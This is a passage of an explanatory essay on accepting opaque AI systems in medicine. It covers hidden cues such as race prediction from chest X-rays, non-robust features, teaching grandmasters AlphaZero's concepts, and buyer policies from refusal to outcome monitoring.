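Researchers have since found some ordinary causes of AI's ability to predict race from medical images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, showed that the way technicians take the films affects the predictions. Sutariya and Petersen say that the position from which the film is taken is one major factor. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, found that a model could identify race from counts of each shade of grey, with no information about where in the film the shades occurred. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of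 demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race from heart ultrasound were weaker, generalised poorly to other institutions, and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used AI to put such differences into words. Their tool describes small samples from two sets of X-rays and proposes differences between them. It then scores each proposed difference *c* on the full sets *A* and *B*:

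score(*c*) = average match between *c* and the films in *A* − average match between *c* and the films in *B*.

The highest-scoring proposals guide another round, in which the tool also zooms in on relevant parts of the films. Shen and colleagues applied the tool to films that a race classifier had labelled "White" or "Asian" with high confidence. It mostly reported differences in medical care, such as where the tip of an implanted port or a breathing tube was.

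These reports are leads that still need testing. The tool describes how two sets of films differ, but that difference may not be what the classifier used to separate them. The classifier was only about 75% accurate. The tool's top suggestion was right 47% of the time on 57 pairs of sets with known differences.

It therefore seems that people can sometimes trace a cue they cannot see in any single film by studying how hospitals produced the films. Production differences may not fully explain the cue, though, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks also recognised race when all the films came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

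A tester can check for harm before anyone finds the cause. Where hospitals record patients' race, the tester can compare a model's errors between racial groups without knowing which pixels reveal race, and Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits. Removing the cue is harder. Sutariya and Petersen cropped chest X-rays to the area around the lungs, which lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.593 on X-rays from another hospital and hardly affected diagnosis. On X-rays from the original hospital, cropping did not lower the AUC for race. If a cue is neither visible to testers nor recorded, they can't compare errors between groups.

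### An artefact or a discovery?

A cue that people can't see may also be real medical evidence. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, by Glocker and colleagues (2023), gives examples in which networks predicted blood pressure, smoking and heart disease risk from photographs of the retina, and patients' pain from X-rays of their knees. Yilun Zhou, a researcher quoted in the World Economic Forum's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, points out that a cancer model that outperforms doctors could be faulty or could have found an early sign of cancer that doctors don't know about. A tester who rejected every model that relied on an unfamiliar cue would lose such discoveries.

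Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that ordinary photographs contain many predictive features that people do not notice. For a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they call a feature *f* useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0.

The feature is robustly useful if this stays true after the worst small change δ that somebody could make to each image:

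E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

Features that are useful but not robust predict the class of normal images, but changes too small for people to notice can reverse them.

To show that networks learn such features, the researchers altered each training photograph very slightly so that an existing network put it in a different, randomly chosen class. They then labelled the photograph with that class. A picture of a dog might therefore be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog to people. A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of normal test photographs, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The visible content of the training pictures had no connection to their labels, so the network must have learned from the imperceptible changes. Those changes must have contained features that also occur in real photographs of cats.

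In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) asks whether such features are suitable for scientific study or are artefacts of how networks process data. A feature could be useful in either case. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact of the camera but can reveal where the sun was. But anyone who relies on an artefact needs to know what produces it, so that they can tell when it will disappear.

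A tester can investigate whether a model relies on a spurious cue without naming the cue. Some patients have X-rays on two machines within a few days. If the model's answers for them change with the machine, the cue probably comes from the equipment. If, among similar healthy-looking patients X-rayed on the same machine, the model flags those who later develop the disease more often than those who stay well, it has probably found something medical. Accuracy at several hospitals is weaker evidence, because the networks that recognised race were accurate at several hospitals too.

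### Teaching people a machine's concepts

People may be able to learn some concepts they lack. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The researchers looked for concepts that could explain why it preferred one line of play to another.

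They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal activity. For each position, they found the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity along the line that AlphaZero chose and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity along a line that it rejected. The concept is therefore at least as strong throughout the chosen line. For plans that aim to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

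Most of these candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They used only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to favour advanced ideas.
2. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, and kept the concept only if this helped the weaker version on new examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
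3. They kept concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could represent better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

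| Grandmaster | Puzzles per round | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move before retreating it, which weakened the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but understood the reason for AlphaZero's move after studying the calculations. That player had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before, and solved two of four afterwards.

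The study gives some hope that people can learn from systems that surpass them, but it is small. The fourth grandmaster's improvement was only one extra correct answer. No comparison group practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. The final puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers kept only the concepts that a weaker network could learn, so the results provide little evidence about the many they discarded.

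It is fairly easy to check whether a new idea is good in chess, but in medicine, learning to recognise a pattern that a model uses is only the first step. If radiologists learned to see a previously invisible pattern, they might identify it as an early sign of disease or as the effect of a particular scanner, and either finding would help an acceptance tester.

Shen and colleagues used their tool to compare X-rays of pneumonia patients who died in hospital with those of patients who survived, matching the groups by age and sex. The patients who died had more fluid and cloudiness in their lungs, which is evidence of severe disease. They also had more tubes and catheters, which show that doctors already considered them very ill. A model that relied on the tubes would have the same weakness as one that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. Once the tool had put both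 differences into words, a doctor could distinguish the signs of disease from the signs of treatment.

### Four policies for opaque systems

A buyer can refuse any system that nobody can fully explain. Refusal makes most sense when a readable model performs about as well, since the buyer gives up little and gains a rule that people can inspect. When no readable model comes close, refusal leads to more missed diagnoses or other errors.

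Suppose, with invented numbers, that a readable model detects 85 of every 100 cancers. An opaque model detects 92 if it is sound, but only 60 if it relies on a spurious cue that is absent at the buyer's hospital. If the probability of that fault is *p*, the opaque model detects on average

92 − 32*p*

cancers out of 100. It beats the readable model only if *p* is below about 22%. If one in five such models is faulty, as in the earlier example, the expected figure is 85.6, so the two are almost equal. A calibrated test that reduced the risk to 2.7% would raise it to about 91. Whether refusal is sensible therefore depends heavily on how well testers can detect the fault by other means. A cautious buyer might also refuse at a lower risk, because the average hides how badly a faulty model would perform.

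Another policy is to accept the system but use it only for tasks and in places where it has been validated, as London proposed for medicine. This prevents a hospital from assuming that a model will work under untested conditions. However, the buyer gives up the system's benefits elsewhere, and must notice when a new scanner or a different group of patients makes the validation out of date. Requiring a person to approve each answer is a weaker limit than it appears, because a radiologist who can't see a spurious cue can't tell when the model is relying on it. Approval works well when the person can check the answer independently, as with a mathematical proof.

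A buyer can also demand explanations of only the properties that matter for acceptance. For an X-ray model, these might include whether its answers depend on tags, the type of scanner or the patient's race. This avoids the theoretical limit because each question concerns one property instead of the whole rule, and testers can answer some of the questions with behavioural tests. However, a model can satisfy every requirement while relying on a cue that is missing from the buyer's list. For the horse classifier, nobody would have listed the copyright tag. An open-ended search for unfamiliar cues can reduce this risk, but its miss rate may be unknown.

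Finally, a buyer can rely on outcomes by testing the system carefully before use and monitoring it afterwards. Monitoring can reveal faults that nobody anticipated. Marzyeh Ghassemi, another researcher quoted in the World Economic Forum's article, warns that explanations make both experts and non-experts overconfident, and wants evidence that people measurably perform better. However, patients bear the harm from a fault until the hospital detects it.

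Finding a fault in the opaque cancer model through monitoring could take a long time. A sound version misses 8% of cancers and a faulty one misses 40%. If the hospital raises an alarm after five or more misses among the first 20 confirmed cancers, it has about a 95% chance of catching the faulty model and a 2% chance of a false alarm. The faulty model will have missed about eight of those 20 cancers. If five in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, the hospital will need to screen about 4,000 people and wait for the missed cancers to come to light. Monitoring is faster where errors show up quickly, as they do when a factory inspects its products twice. It is a poor safeguard where a single error could be catastrophic, or where nobody ever learns the right answer.

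A buyer can combine these policies. A hospital might require tests for tags, scanner type and race, begin at one site where radiologists read every film independently, and extend the system's use only after enough confirmed cases. The independent readings would show some errors within days instead of months, but the hospital would save no radiologists' time while they continued.
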